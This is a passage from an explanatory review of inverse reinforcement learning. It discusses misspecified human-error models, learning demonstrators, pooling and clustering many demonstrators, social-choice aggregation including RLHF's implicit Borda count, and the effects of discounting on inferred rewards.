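This result doesn't necessarily contradict the success of the exact algorithm in the 2019 study, because the two studies measured different things. Chan and colleagues scored the probability of the complete reward function, while Shah and colleagues scored the behaviour that the inferred reward function led to, and scoring well mostly required finding the best square. A biased demonstrator may show where the best square is and still mislead the learner about the rest of the reward function.

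Chan and colleagues also found evidence that a moderately good model of error is enough. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better. But a learner needed a precise model of a person's errors to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

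These experiments used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that to score the results for real people, they would have needed to know those people's true rewards, and finding those rewards would have required first deciding which biases the people had.

### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how far a small error in the model of a person can distort the inferred reward. Their first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, where a driver can choose any angle. It shows that, for any recorded data and any assumed model, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every reward, and the learner could still infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

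The proof designs this person to fit the data. Suppose the record contains a steering angle of 3.1416 degrees. Under one particular unusual reward, the imagined driver is far more likely than the model predicts to choose angles extremely close to 3.1416. The range is so narrow that the driver's overall behaviour hardly changes. But the learner picks whichever reward makes the recorded angles most probable, so only the driver's behaviour inside that range affects its choice. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice, which seems right, since a real driver's habits can't depend on which angles a researcher will later record.

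Their second theorem gives conditions under which the error stays under control. Let θ* stand for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, and let π* be the person's real policy and π̃ the assumed one. Then, on average over possible data,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The KL divergence on the right is a standard measure of how badly the model π̃ predicts the choices of π*, averaged here over the states the person visits. It is zero for a perfect model. Halving this average halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward.

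The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the fit must keep getting worse as the candidate reward moves away from the one that best explains an action, and c measures how quickly. If raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that violates it. They also assume that only one set of parameters fits best, which sets aside ordinary reward ambiguity.

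The guarantee can be very loose. For a person who misjudges the effects of actions, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2|A| · R_max · Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and Δ the largest total error in the person's transition probabilities for any action. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, the limit is 100, which is far too high to rule out a useless model. The theorem is better evidence that improving the model improves the reward than that any particular model is good enough.

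In simulations on grids and in a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad. It started with a model of a near-optimal player. As the researchers mixed in more of the imitation program, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

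This is encouraging, but the improved model came from the behaviour it was meant to explain, in a game where the researchers knew what the players were trying to do. The theorem has the same limitation, because its right-hand side compares the person with the model at the true reward θ*, and nobody can calculate that without knowing the reward. If the hospital patient were anti-rational, the assumed model would be far from the truth, but the record of unopened letters would be the same. The result therefore answers Armstrong and Mindermann only for someone who already accepts that people are roughly rational.

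### A demonstrator who is still learning

In most of these error models, a person keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, but real beginners improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a film service whose viewer is still learning which films they like. The program has data on what the viewer chooses but not on how much they enjoy it.

Their first model assumes only that the viewer has no regret in the long run. Write R(a) for the reward of choosing genre a, between 0 and 1, and aₜ for the viewer's choice at time t. After T films,

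maxₐ Σₜ R(a) − Σₜ R(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

where f(T) grows more slowly than T. The left side is the reward the viewer has missed by not choosing the best genre from the start. The average loss per film therefore shrinks towards zero.

A simple program can do almost as well as this viewer. It gives a reward of 1 to the genre the viewer chose last and 0 to all the others, so it always recommends the previous choice. Each recommendation is as good as that choice was, so the program's total loss is at most f(T) plus 1 for its first recommendation. If f(T) is the square root of T, the average loss after 10,000 films is at most about 0.01. In a task with several states, the program stores the last action in each, and the bound becomes f(T) plus the number of states.

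But the program cannot recover the reward function. Suppose there are two genres and the viewer picks thrillers every time. This viewer has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, or if both are worth ½. The two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so any guess is at least 0.35 away from one of them. Observing more choices doesn't reduce this error, because the viewer behaves identically in both cases. If the service runs out of thrillers, the program can't predict whether a comedy would be an acceptable substitute.

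The second model assumes that the viewer chooses by Boltzmann rationality, based on estimates of the rewards that become more accurate over time. Now the less attractive genres keep turning up, at rates that reveal how much less attractive they are. The program counts the share of films p(a) that the viewer has chosen from each genre, and calculates

R(a) = (1/β) · (log p(a) − average of log p over all genres) + σ/|A|

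Here σ is the sum of the rewards of all genres, and |A| is the number of genres. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the viewer's choices, so the program needs σ to find a unique answer. With β = 1, σ = 0 and shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the inferred rewards are about 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96.

The shares include early choices, which the viewer made with poor estimates, but those choices matter less as the record grows. If the viewer's total estimation error grows like the square root of T, the program's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error goes to zero. The guarantee is weak for genres the viewer rarely picks, because the bound divides by the smallest probability of any choice.

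The normalisation is a stronger assumption in a task with many states, because the program then recovers action values and must know their sum in every state. The program can learn from choices only how the actions available in one state compare with each other, so the sum provides the missing information about how good each state is overall. Knowing the sum removes much of the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues proved for Boltzmann behaviour. The program must also know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, since its viewer ends up with perfect estimates. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold for this viewer under their other two measures of success.

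Giles and Chan (2020) were more optimistic about beginners in an earlier study, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. They describe two buttons, one that usually gives an apple and one that usually gives a banana. In the extreme case, both give either fruit half the time, so an experienced person has no reason to prefer one button and their choices reveal nothing. A beginner who gets a banana and presses the same button again probably likes bananas, while one who switches probably wanted an apple.

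Giles and Chan also simulated beginners on a small grid with 25 candidate reward functions. A beginner could reveal more than an experienced demonstrator when choices were fairly random (β = 2), but revealed less when choices were more reliable (β = 10). These gains depended on the program modelling the beginner as someone still learning. When it treated a beginner as experienced, the true reward's probability after 181 recorded attempts was barely above the 4 per cent it started with. A roughly correct model of how the beginner learned was usually enough to avoid this. In one case, the program gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent across a wide range of wrong settings for the learning rule.

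This doesn't contradict the 2026 negative result. Giles and Chan's program is given the beginner's update rule and the outcome of each attempt, and it can calculate how a person with each candidate reward would have reacted. The no-regret viewer in the negative result may follow any rule, including picking the best genre from the first evening and never showing a reaction.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, make an even more specific assumption, that the agent changes its policy by small steps in the direction that increases its reward, as many reinforcement learning programs do. Each step is proportional to the reward just received, so an observer who can estimate the policy before and after a step can work backwards to the reward. Their program estimates the changing policy by grouping attempts made close together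 in time. A larger group provides more data, but it mixes policies that differ more. The method worked on simple simulated navigation tasks where the observer knew the agent's step size, but nobody has a comparable figure for a person.

Engineers can avoid the problem of inexperienced demonstrators by letting people practise before recording them. Giles and Chan found that treating a beginner as experienced did the most damage in the earliest attempts, which supports this approach. It works for landing a simulated spacecraft, but people choose a career or decide how to care for a dying parent only a few times in their lives, so most of the available data on such choices comes from beginners.

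## A single demonstrator with a single reward

To learn from decisions as rare as choosing a career, a system would have to pool many people's behaviour. Most IRL algorithms treat the pooled data as if one person had produced it. In Bayesian IRL, the same reward function R appears in every factor of the likelihood, whoever made the choice. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm averages the features of all the recordings into a single target. Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), observe that this assumption is hard to guarantee in practice, because researchers often gather data from several agents who may want different things.

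### One set of weights for 25 taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pooled the trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted one set of weights to all of them. Their method fills a gap in the 2004 algorithm, which gave no way to choose among the many policies that match a demonstrator's feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the totals and is otherwise as evenly spread as possible, which means the one with the highest entropy. When every action has a certain result, as on a road map, that distribution is

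P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Σ exp(w·f(path′))

Here f(path) is the list of feature totals along the path and w is the list of weights, so w·f(path) is the path's reward. The sum is over all the paths the driver could have taken. Two paths with the same reward are equally probable, and a path whose reward is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

To find the weights, the program compares the drivers' average feature totals with those the model predicts. If the drivers cover 6 miles of interstate on an average trip and the model predicts 5, the program raises the weight on interstate miles. It stops when all the totals match, so the result has the same guarantee as the 2004 algorithm. Because a city has too many paths to list, the program works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways onward from each junction. It then works forwards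 to find how often the model predicts drivers will take each road.

Maximum entropy IRL gives a different distribution over routes from a model that applies Boltzmann rationality at each junction using the value of the best route onward. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the destination, and two of them share their first road. The junction-by-junction model gives each first road half the traffic, so the two routes that share a road get 25 per cent each and the third gets 50. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third. So does the version of Boltzmann rationality that Cao and colleagues derive, because its Q-values include a bonus for the choice still to come.

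The taxi data covered 12 weeks, more than 3,000 hours and over 100,000 miles. Ziebart and colleagues split it into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. The map had over 300,000 road segments, but the model described each path with only 22 feature totals, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. When given the start and destination of a new trip, the model's most probable path covered 79 per cent of the driver's route on average. Always predicting the fastest route gave 72 per cent, and the junction-by-junction model gave 77 per cent.

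Ziebart and colleagues call what they learned the drivers' "collective utility function", but it need not match any individual driver's preferences. If 15 drivers always took a bridge and the other 10 always took a tunnel, the pooled model would give every driver a 60 per cent chance of taking the bridge. This would be correct for the fleet as a whole but wrong for every driver, since the fitted rewards would show a mild preference for the bridge that none of them has.

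Pooling the drivers' data probably did little harm here. Their goals differed most in destination, and the model received the destination of each trip. They all drove for a living, so they had reason to arrive quickly, which is why travel time alone predicted so much of their behaviour. The test trips came from the same fleet, so an average was a reasonable guess, and a wrong guess about a route delays someone by only a few minutes. But Ziebart and colleagues did not fit separate weights for each driver, so we can't tell from their results how much of the remaining error came from differences in taste.

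### Sorting demonstrations by intention

Pooling does more harm when demonstrators want opposite things, like the nice and nasty drivers of 2004. The usual repair is to sort the recordings into groups and learn a reward for each. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, do this without labels saying who made which recording or why. Their algorithm alternates between guessing the groups and learning the rewards:

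1. Choose a number of clusters K, and give each cluster random reward weights and a random share ρ of the recordings.
2. For each recording i and cluster j, compute the probability zᵢⱼ that the recording belongs there. This is proportional to ρⱼ times the probability of all the recorded actions under cluster j's reward.
3. Set each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over the recordings. Run IRL again for each cluster, counting recording i with weight zᵢⱼ.
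4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Suppose a recording has probability 0.02 under a cluster for avoiding puddles and 0.005 under one for ignoring them, and the clusters' shares are 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying each probability by its cluster's share gives 0.008 and 0.003, so the recording counts 73 per cent towards the first cluster and 27 per cent towards the second.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 walks across a small grid with puddles. Five came from a walker who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm could use five clusters, but it found only two distinct ways of behaving, and the other clusters were copies of these. It sorted the clear cases correctly and divided the ambiguous ones, such as a walk by the second walker that happened to miss the puddles, between clusters. In a highway simulator, a person drove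 in four styles, and the algorithm then had to learn from a new recording of one of them. It made much better use of the data when it clustered the earlier recordings than when it ignored them or pooled all the recordings.

The engineer still has to choose K, the number of clusters. Choi and Kim remove this choice with a Dirichlet process, a statistical model that allows any number of clusters. Before the program accounts for how well the reward functions fit the recordings, a recording joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the number of recordings already in it, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. Recordings therefore tend to join large clusters, but an unusual demonstrator can still get a separate reward function. Choi and Kim compared the methods on three simulated drivers with three recordings each. The shortfall in the table is the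 reward a driver would lose by following the inferred reward function instead of their own.

| Method | Average shortfall | Clusters found (3 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate IRL for each recording | 0.52 | – |
| 2011 algorithm, at most 3 clusters | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| 2011 algorithm, at most 6 clusters | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 |

The 2011 algorithm often settled on a poor grouping, and merging two drivers was far worse than learning from each recording alone. In a second test, four *Mario Bros* players each supplied three recordings. The Dirichlet process version put one coin collector's game in the expert player's cluster and split another player's games between two clusters. The reward for the coin collectors' cluster was 1 for a coin and −0.81 for killing an enemy, which fits their style.

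### Adding up rewards that have no common scale

Clustering can show that some players want coins and others want to kill enemies, but not what a machine should do when it has to act for both. When Babeş-Vroman and colleagues are unsure which cluster a new recording belongs to, they add up the clusters' rewards, weighting each by the probability that its cluster is the right one. This makes sense for a single driver whose intention is uncertain. An engineer could use the same sum for a group, replacing the probabilities with each cluster's share of the population, but the answer would then depend on something behaviour can't reveal.

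Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, share a machine that sets the heating at night. Ana prefers a warm flat and Ben a cool one. The machine infers a reward function for each from what they do when the other is away, and picks the setting with the higher total reward.

| | Ana's rewards (A, B) | Ben's rewards (A, B) | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 2 | 3 |
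| Ana's rewards times three | 6, 0 | 0, 3 | 6 | 3 |

The first estimate makes the flat cool, and the second makes it warm. If Ana always picks the best option, she chooses A under both, so the machine can't infer from her behaviour which row is right. It can't infer this from Ben's behaviour either.

Random mistakes may seem to help, because under Boltzmann rationality the strength of a preference affects how often a person slips. For two options, the formula becomes

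P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

With β = 1 and a gap of 2, Ana chooses A 88 per cent of the time. With β = 1/3 and a gap of 6, the exponent is still −2, so the percentage is the same. In longer tasks, tripling every reward triples every Q-value, and dividing β by three cancels the change, so the probability of every action in every state stays the same. The data can therefore determine only the product of β and the scale of the reward.

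A machine that assumes the same β for everyone therefore interprets more consistent choices as stronger preferences. If Ben picks B 95 per cent of the time, it will infer that he has more at stake than Ana, though Ana may be less consistent because she finds the thermostat confusing. Maximum entropy IRL has no β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 for everyone, so it assigns smaller reward weights to a driver who strays from the best route than to a careful driver with the same tastes.

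Tasks with known rewards don't solve the problem of comparing rewards between people either. Paying people in lottery tickets can fix the scale within one person, but it doesn't establish how much a ticket matters to Ana compared with Ben.

Researchers usually assume a scale for the rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, assume that every person's rewards lie between 0 and 1 when they analyse how much a group can lose under different methods. An engineer could go further and stretch each person's rewards so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. The warm flat (A) and the cool flat (B) would then tie. Suppose there is a third option, leaving the windows open (C). Ana likes it as little as a cool flat, and Ben, who can't stand the street noise, gives it −6. Stretching Ben's rewards now gives B 1, A 0.67 and C 0, so the totals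 are 1.67 for A and 1 for B. Adding an option that neither of them would choose has broken the tie in favour of a warm flat. Stretching may still be a fair way to give people an equal say, but someone has to judge whether it is.

### Voting rules, chosen and unchosen

Rankings avoid the problem of scale, because tripling Ana's rewards leaves her order of preference unchanged. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose that developers choose openly among the rules that researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, have examined for decades. In one version, a jury ranks a chatbot's possible answers, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the system learns its reward from the combined ranking. In another, a model predicts how each of a representative sample of people would rate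 an answer, and an explicit formula combines the ratings, which again requires a common scale.

The rule for combining people's rankings affects the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place and one for a second: C gets 25, B 24 and A 20 | C, B, A |
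| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out; A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A; the rule ignores the narrowest win, A over B | B, C, A |

Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule avoids all such trouble. Suppose a rule must turn any set of rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order A and B based only on how people rank those two. Only a rule that always follows one person meets these conditions. Rankings also discard strength of feeling, so someone who slightly prefers a cool flat counts as much as someone made ill by the heat.

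Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies a voting rule even if its developers never chose one. People compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, and a program fits a single reward function to everyone's choices, assuming Boltzmann rationality with two options at a time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and a reward for each answer that can be set independently, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating another. In a short proof, Halpern and colleagues show that at the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal the rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, so answers that win more often have higher rewards.

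Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather see content other than information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users prefer the other content by 1 unit of reward each, and 20 per cent prefer the grant information by 10 units each. If everyone picks what they prefer, the reward fitted to their choices is higher for the other content by ln(80/20), about 1.4, but the average of the users' own rewards is higher for the grant information by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

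Pooled demonstrations also amount to a vote. If maximum entropy IRL could set the reward for each path between two points independently, its best fit would give each path a probability equal to the share of trips that took it, and so would rank paths by first choices alone. For the 23 voters, this gives a fourth ranking, B, A, C. Limiting the reward to a short list of features makes the rule harder to describe and can make it worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a program that fits comparisons can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule.

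Tracking who made each choice preserves some of the information that pooling loses. With one comparison per person, a population of indifferent people can look the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. Long recordings of each demonstrator should help in a similar way.

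People who know how a machine combines their preferences can also take advantage of it. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By reporting 0, the third person lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 they want. If the machine used the median instead, the result would stay at 6. With demonstrations, Ben could gain by never touching the heating when Ana is away, since a machine that assumes equal β would take his consistency for an intense preference.

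### Learning the values of groups

Recent work tries to learn which values people weigh against each other while preserving the differences between people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first learn a reward function for each named value, such as efficiency or sustainability, from experts' examples. They then use IRL on each agent's choices to learn how heavily that agent weighs each value.

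In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' running example, a trip through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1 scores the routes −5.6 and −5.4, and so takes the highway, even though efficiency has the larger weight. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat weights of (2, 1) and (⅔, ⅓) as equivalent, which is correct for predicting one traveller's route. But the first pair is three times the second, and a factor of three was enough to reverse the choice for Ana and Ben.

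Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to whole societies in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They use comparisons between pairs of recorded behaviours, because demonstrations may show only which behaviour is best and not how the others compare. Their program groups agents that weigh values similarly and learns a policy for each group. In a simulated fire rescue, 15 agents held five value systems, with different weights on professional practice and on saving lives at all costs. The program usually found four groups, and the rewards it learned matched the agents' comparisons about 97 per cent of the time. In a driving task with 28 agents and 14 value systems, it found four to six groups and matched the comparisons about 91 per cent of the time.

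Everyone in these experiments was simulated, although *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), by the same team, applied an earlier version of the method to real data on one-off decisions. Both 2026 papers assume that people broadly agree on what each value means, though the first acknowledges that fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. The first paper also excludes agents who want less of a value, so it cannot represent the nasty driver. Giving each group its own policy leaves open what to do when the groups must share one fire engine.

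### One assistant for one user

A personal assistant can avoid much of this. If it serves one user and learns only from that user, it does not have to add up different people's rewards, and tripling all of the user's rewards would not change what it does. Ziebart and colleagues suggested personalising routes by observing a single driver. In chatbot training, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) found in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that averaging over different users gives inaccurate rewards and serves some subgroups badly, and they developed a personalised alternative. One user supplies less data than many users do, but clustering can help by letting the program start from the rewards of similar people. The single-reward assumption is much safer for an assistant that learns from one user, provided that the user's goals do not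 change.

This defence works for choosing someone's music, but it fails for Ana and Ben, even if each has a loyal assistant, because they share one boiler. Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate AI systems for separate groups may come into conflict, and that some decisions can't be split. A national government may need a single system for all its citizens.

The user's preferences do cover other people to some extent, since most drivers would give up a minute to avoid waking the people on a residential street. An assistant that learned this would take the main road, but it would give the residents' sleep only as much weight as its user does, and the residents may value it far more. The residents are also not demonstrators in the data. Pittsburgh's taxi model had features for speed, lanes and turns, and it learned how to weigh them only from the drivers, so sorting those drivers into better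 clusters would not have given the people living along the route any weight.

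## A known task horizon

The Pittsburgh taxi model received the destination of every trip, so it didn't have to infer how far ahead the drivers were planning. Steinhardt and Evans note that in most IRL problems, the engineer gives the algorithm either a horizon or a discount factor γ in advance. With a horizon of 50 steps, nothing after step 50 counts, while a discount factor makes later rewards count for less without ever cutting them off. Discounting can also represent uncertainty about when the task will end, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022). With γ = 0.9, the agent acts as though the task had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each step.

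Parking a car has a natural end, and an engineer can see roughly how many steps it takes, but an observer can't identify such an end for a career or a friendship. Someone who stays late at the office may be thinking of tomorrow's meeting or of a promotion in five years.

### What the discount factor does to the inferred reward

Suppose someone with discount factor γ takes 1 unit of reward now instead of R units ten steps later. If they choose perfectly, 1 is at least γ¹⁰R, so R is at most 1/γ¹⁰. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that R is at most about 2.87, while one that assumes γ = 0.99 concludes that R is at most about 1.11. If R is really 2 and the person's discount factor is 0.9, the learner that assumes 0.99 rules out the true value of R after one observation.

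Observing the same choice repeatedly doesn't separate the reward from the discount factor. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, a person who takes the immediate unit 60 per cent of the time must satisfy 1 − γ¹⁰R = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. This gives R ≈ 1.71 for γ = 0.9 and R ≈ 0.66 for γ = 0.99, so the assumed discount factor determines whether the person appears to value the later outcome more or less than the immediate one. Both estimates fit the recorded choices exactly, and their predictions differ only when the delay changes. If it shrinks to two steps, the estimate for γ = 0.9 predicts that the person will take the immediate unit 41 per cent of the time, and the estimate for γ = 0.99 predicts 59 per cent.

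Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove a much more alarming result. However small the error in the assumed discount factor, the learner can infer a reward function that has almost nothing to do with the true one. Their argument uses a standard way of changing a reward function without changing behaviour. Give each state s any number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel, apart from a constant for the starting state, so the agent has no reason to act differently. For an agent with a slightly different discount factor γ′, the cancellation leaves a remainder of

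(γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

at every step. With γ = 0.90 and γ′ = 0.91, the remainder is only a hundredth of Φ(s′), but Φ(s′) can be as large as one likes, and the remainder can then swamp everything else in the reward.

This is a worst case. A system that plans with the same wrong γ in the same environment still reproduces the person's behaviour. The error matters when the system plans with a different γ or in a different environment. Skalse and Abate also suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is still included. In the ten-step example, only one number, R, is unknown, and changing γ from 0.900 to 0.901 changes its estimate by about 1 per cent. The theorem is most worrying for flexible reward functions, such as neural networks, which could represent an enormous Φ.

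### Putting things off

A single discount factor also implies that people never change their minds merely because time passes, but many do. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, this person takes the $100. Hyperbolic discounting produces such reversals. It multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the person discounts.

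Steinhardt and Evans show how this can mislead IRL. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives her a reward of −1, finishing brings her a later reward R, and finishing earlier is very slightly better. She waits until the last possible day. The learner knows the reward for working and has to infer R.

With an ordinary discount factor, no value of R explains her behaviour. If the reward arrives a day after the work, working today is worth −1 + γR, and planning to work tomorrow is worth γ times as much. She should therefore work today if that value is positive and never if it is negative. A learner that assumes optimal choices with random noise treats each day of waiting as evidence that R is too small to justify the work, and after six days it assigns this a very high probability. When she finally does the task, the learner attributes the whole sequence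 to noise, and its estimate of R returns roughly to where it started.

Hyperbolic discounting explains the delay. Take k = 1 and R = 2.5. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow, viewed from today, is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, so Alice waits. The next morning the same comparison makes her wait again. On the last day her only alternative is not doing the task, which is worth 0, so she works. Steinhardt and Evans's second learner allowed for this kind of discounting, with k unknown, and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task. An assistant relying on the learner that allows only for noise would have good reason to clear the paper from her calendar on day seven, before the deadline.

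Knowing k would still not settle how Alice plans. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. People with these same rewards and discounting can still behave differently. A resolute person joins and exercises as planned. A naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never join.

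Their main theorem shows that even unlimited data on a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally leaves the reward function too ambiguous to work out what would be best under ordinary discounting. This holds in nearly every environment they consider, unless the two kinds of discounting happen to lead to the same first step. An assistant planning more patiently than Alice does would need to work this out. It could do so in her case, because R is the only unknown and the form of the task rules out most alternatives. The proofs cover only tasks that are certain to end, since hyperbolic discounting can otherwise give infinite total reward.

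Deciding which of a person's conflicting preferences to favor is harder than resolving ambiguity. Someone who joins a gym because they want to exercise may want to go home an hour later. A designer who treats going home as a lapse has sided with the earlier preference, but that choice does not follow from the attendance record.

### Ninety-nine dull days

Patient people cause a different problem. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors about how the work leads to the goal would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent.

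A more careful score doesn't remove the difficulty. If the model of enjoyment gives the dull task a probability of 0.99 every day, it gives the full record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01. A model with the right goal scores higher only if it gives each day's action a probability of at least about 0.946 on average. That average could easily be lower if the person takes the occasional day off for reasons the model lacks.

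The wrong model fails once circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the model predicts that the person will keep doing the dull work, and a system optimising the inferred reward might offer them more of it.

One reply is that the details of people's behaviour would reveal their goal, since people read differently when studying for an exam than when reading for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable, but note that language models built on grammatical trees had predicted the next word worse than models that ignored grammar. Today's language models have no trees built in either, yet they handle nested sentences well. This suggests that a large enough predictor can learn hidden structure by itself, though it would need records that show the structure.

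Records that follow the same people over a long period, which economists call panel data, are scarce. Internet companies more often have snapshots of many different people, known as repeated cross-sections, which don't show how each person changes. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points between two polls of different voters, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have switched to her while 4 per cent left. Similarly, if a snapshot of 100 people shows 99 doing dull work and one enjoying a success, they may all be following the same 100-day plan from different starting dates, or 99 of them may like dull work.

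Some companies hold years of online data on individual users, but these records can omit the outcomes people were working toward. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student whose course notes and Wikipedia visits appear in the log, while the exam and the internship it led to probably don't. More complete records would solve this part of the problem, and Rohin Shah notes in his introduction to the post that it would disappear if the learner had a person's entire policy.

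### Learning how far ahead people look

The obvious fix is to infer the discounting along with the reward. Evans and colleagues gave their program a range of possible agents that differed in their preferences, beliefs, how noisily they chose and how steeply they discounted. Agents could be naive or sophisticated, or not discount at all. Each restaurant on the grid had an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a doughnut could be tempting up close but worth less overall than a meal at the vegetarian café.

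In one test, the agent ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking a long detour to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. The program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 0.59. A version that did not allow for time-inconsistent agents inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The program found an explanation that a standard learner misses, but the human judges were too evenly split to show that the explanation is right.

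Economists have studied the same problem for longer, using dynamic discrete choice models. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that choices alone cannot determine the discount factor, so researchers usually fix it at a plausible value. To estimate it, they need something that changes a person's future prospects without changing the present payoffs, though assumptions about the payoffs can also help. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, show that conditions from economic theory, such as a payoff always rising with some quantity, can sometimes determine the discount factor even when they don't fully determine the payoffs.

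Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, use the passage of time. A firm decides at each date whether to repair a machine. The repair costs the same and works equally well throughout, but a firm whose contract is about to end has less time to benefit. If it treats the same machine differently at different dates, the reason must lie in the future. Comparing two dates removes the immediate payoffs and leaves γ multiplied by an unknown change in the value of a good machine. A third date makes it possible to eliminate that unknown. For a machine that is either good or worn,

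γ = z₁ / (d(h₂ − h₃) + ρz₂)

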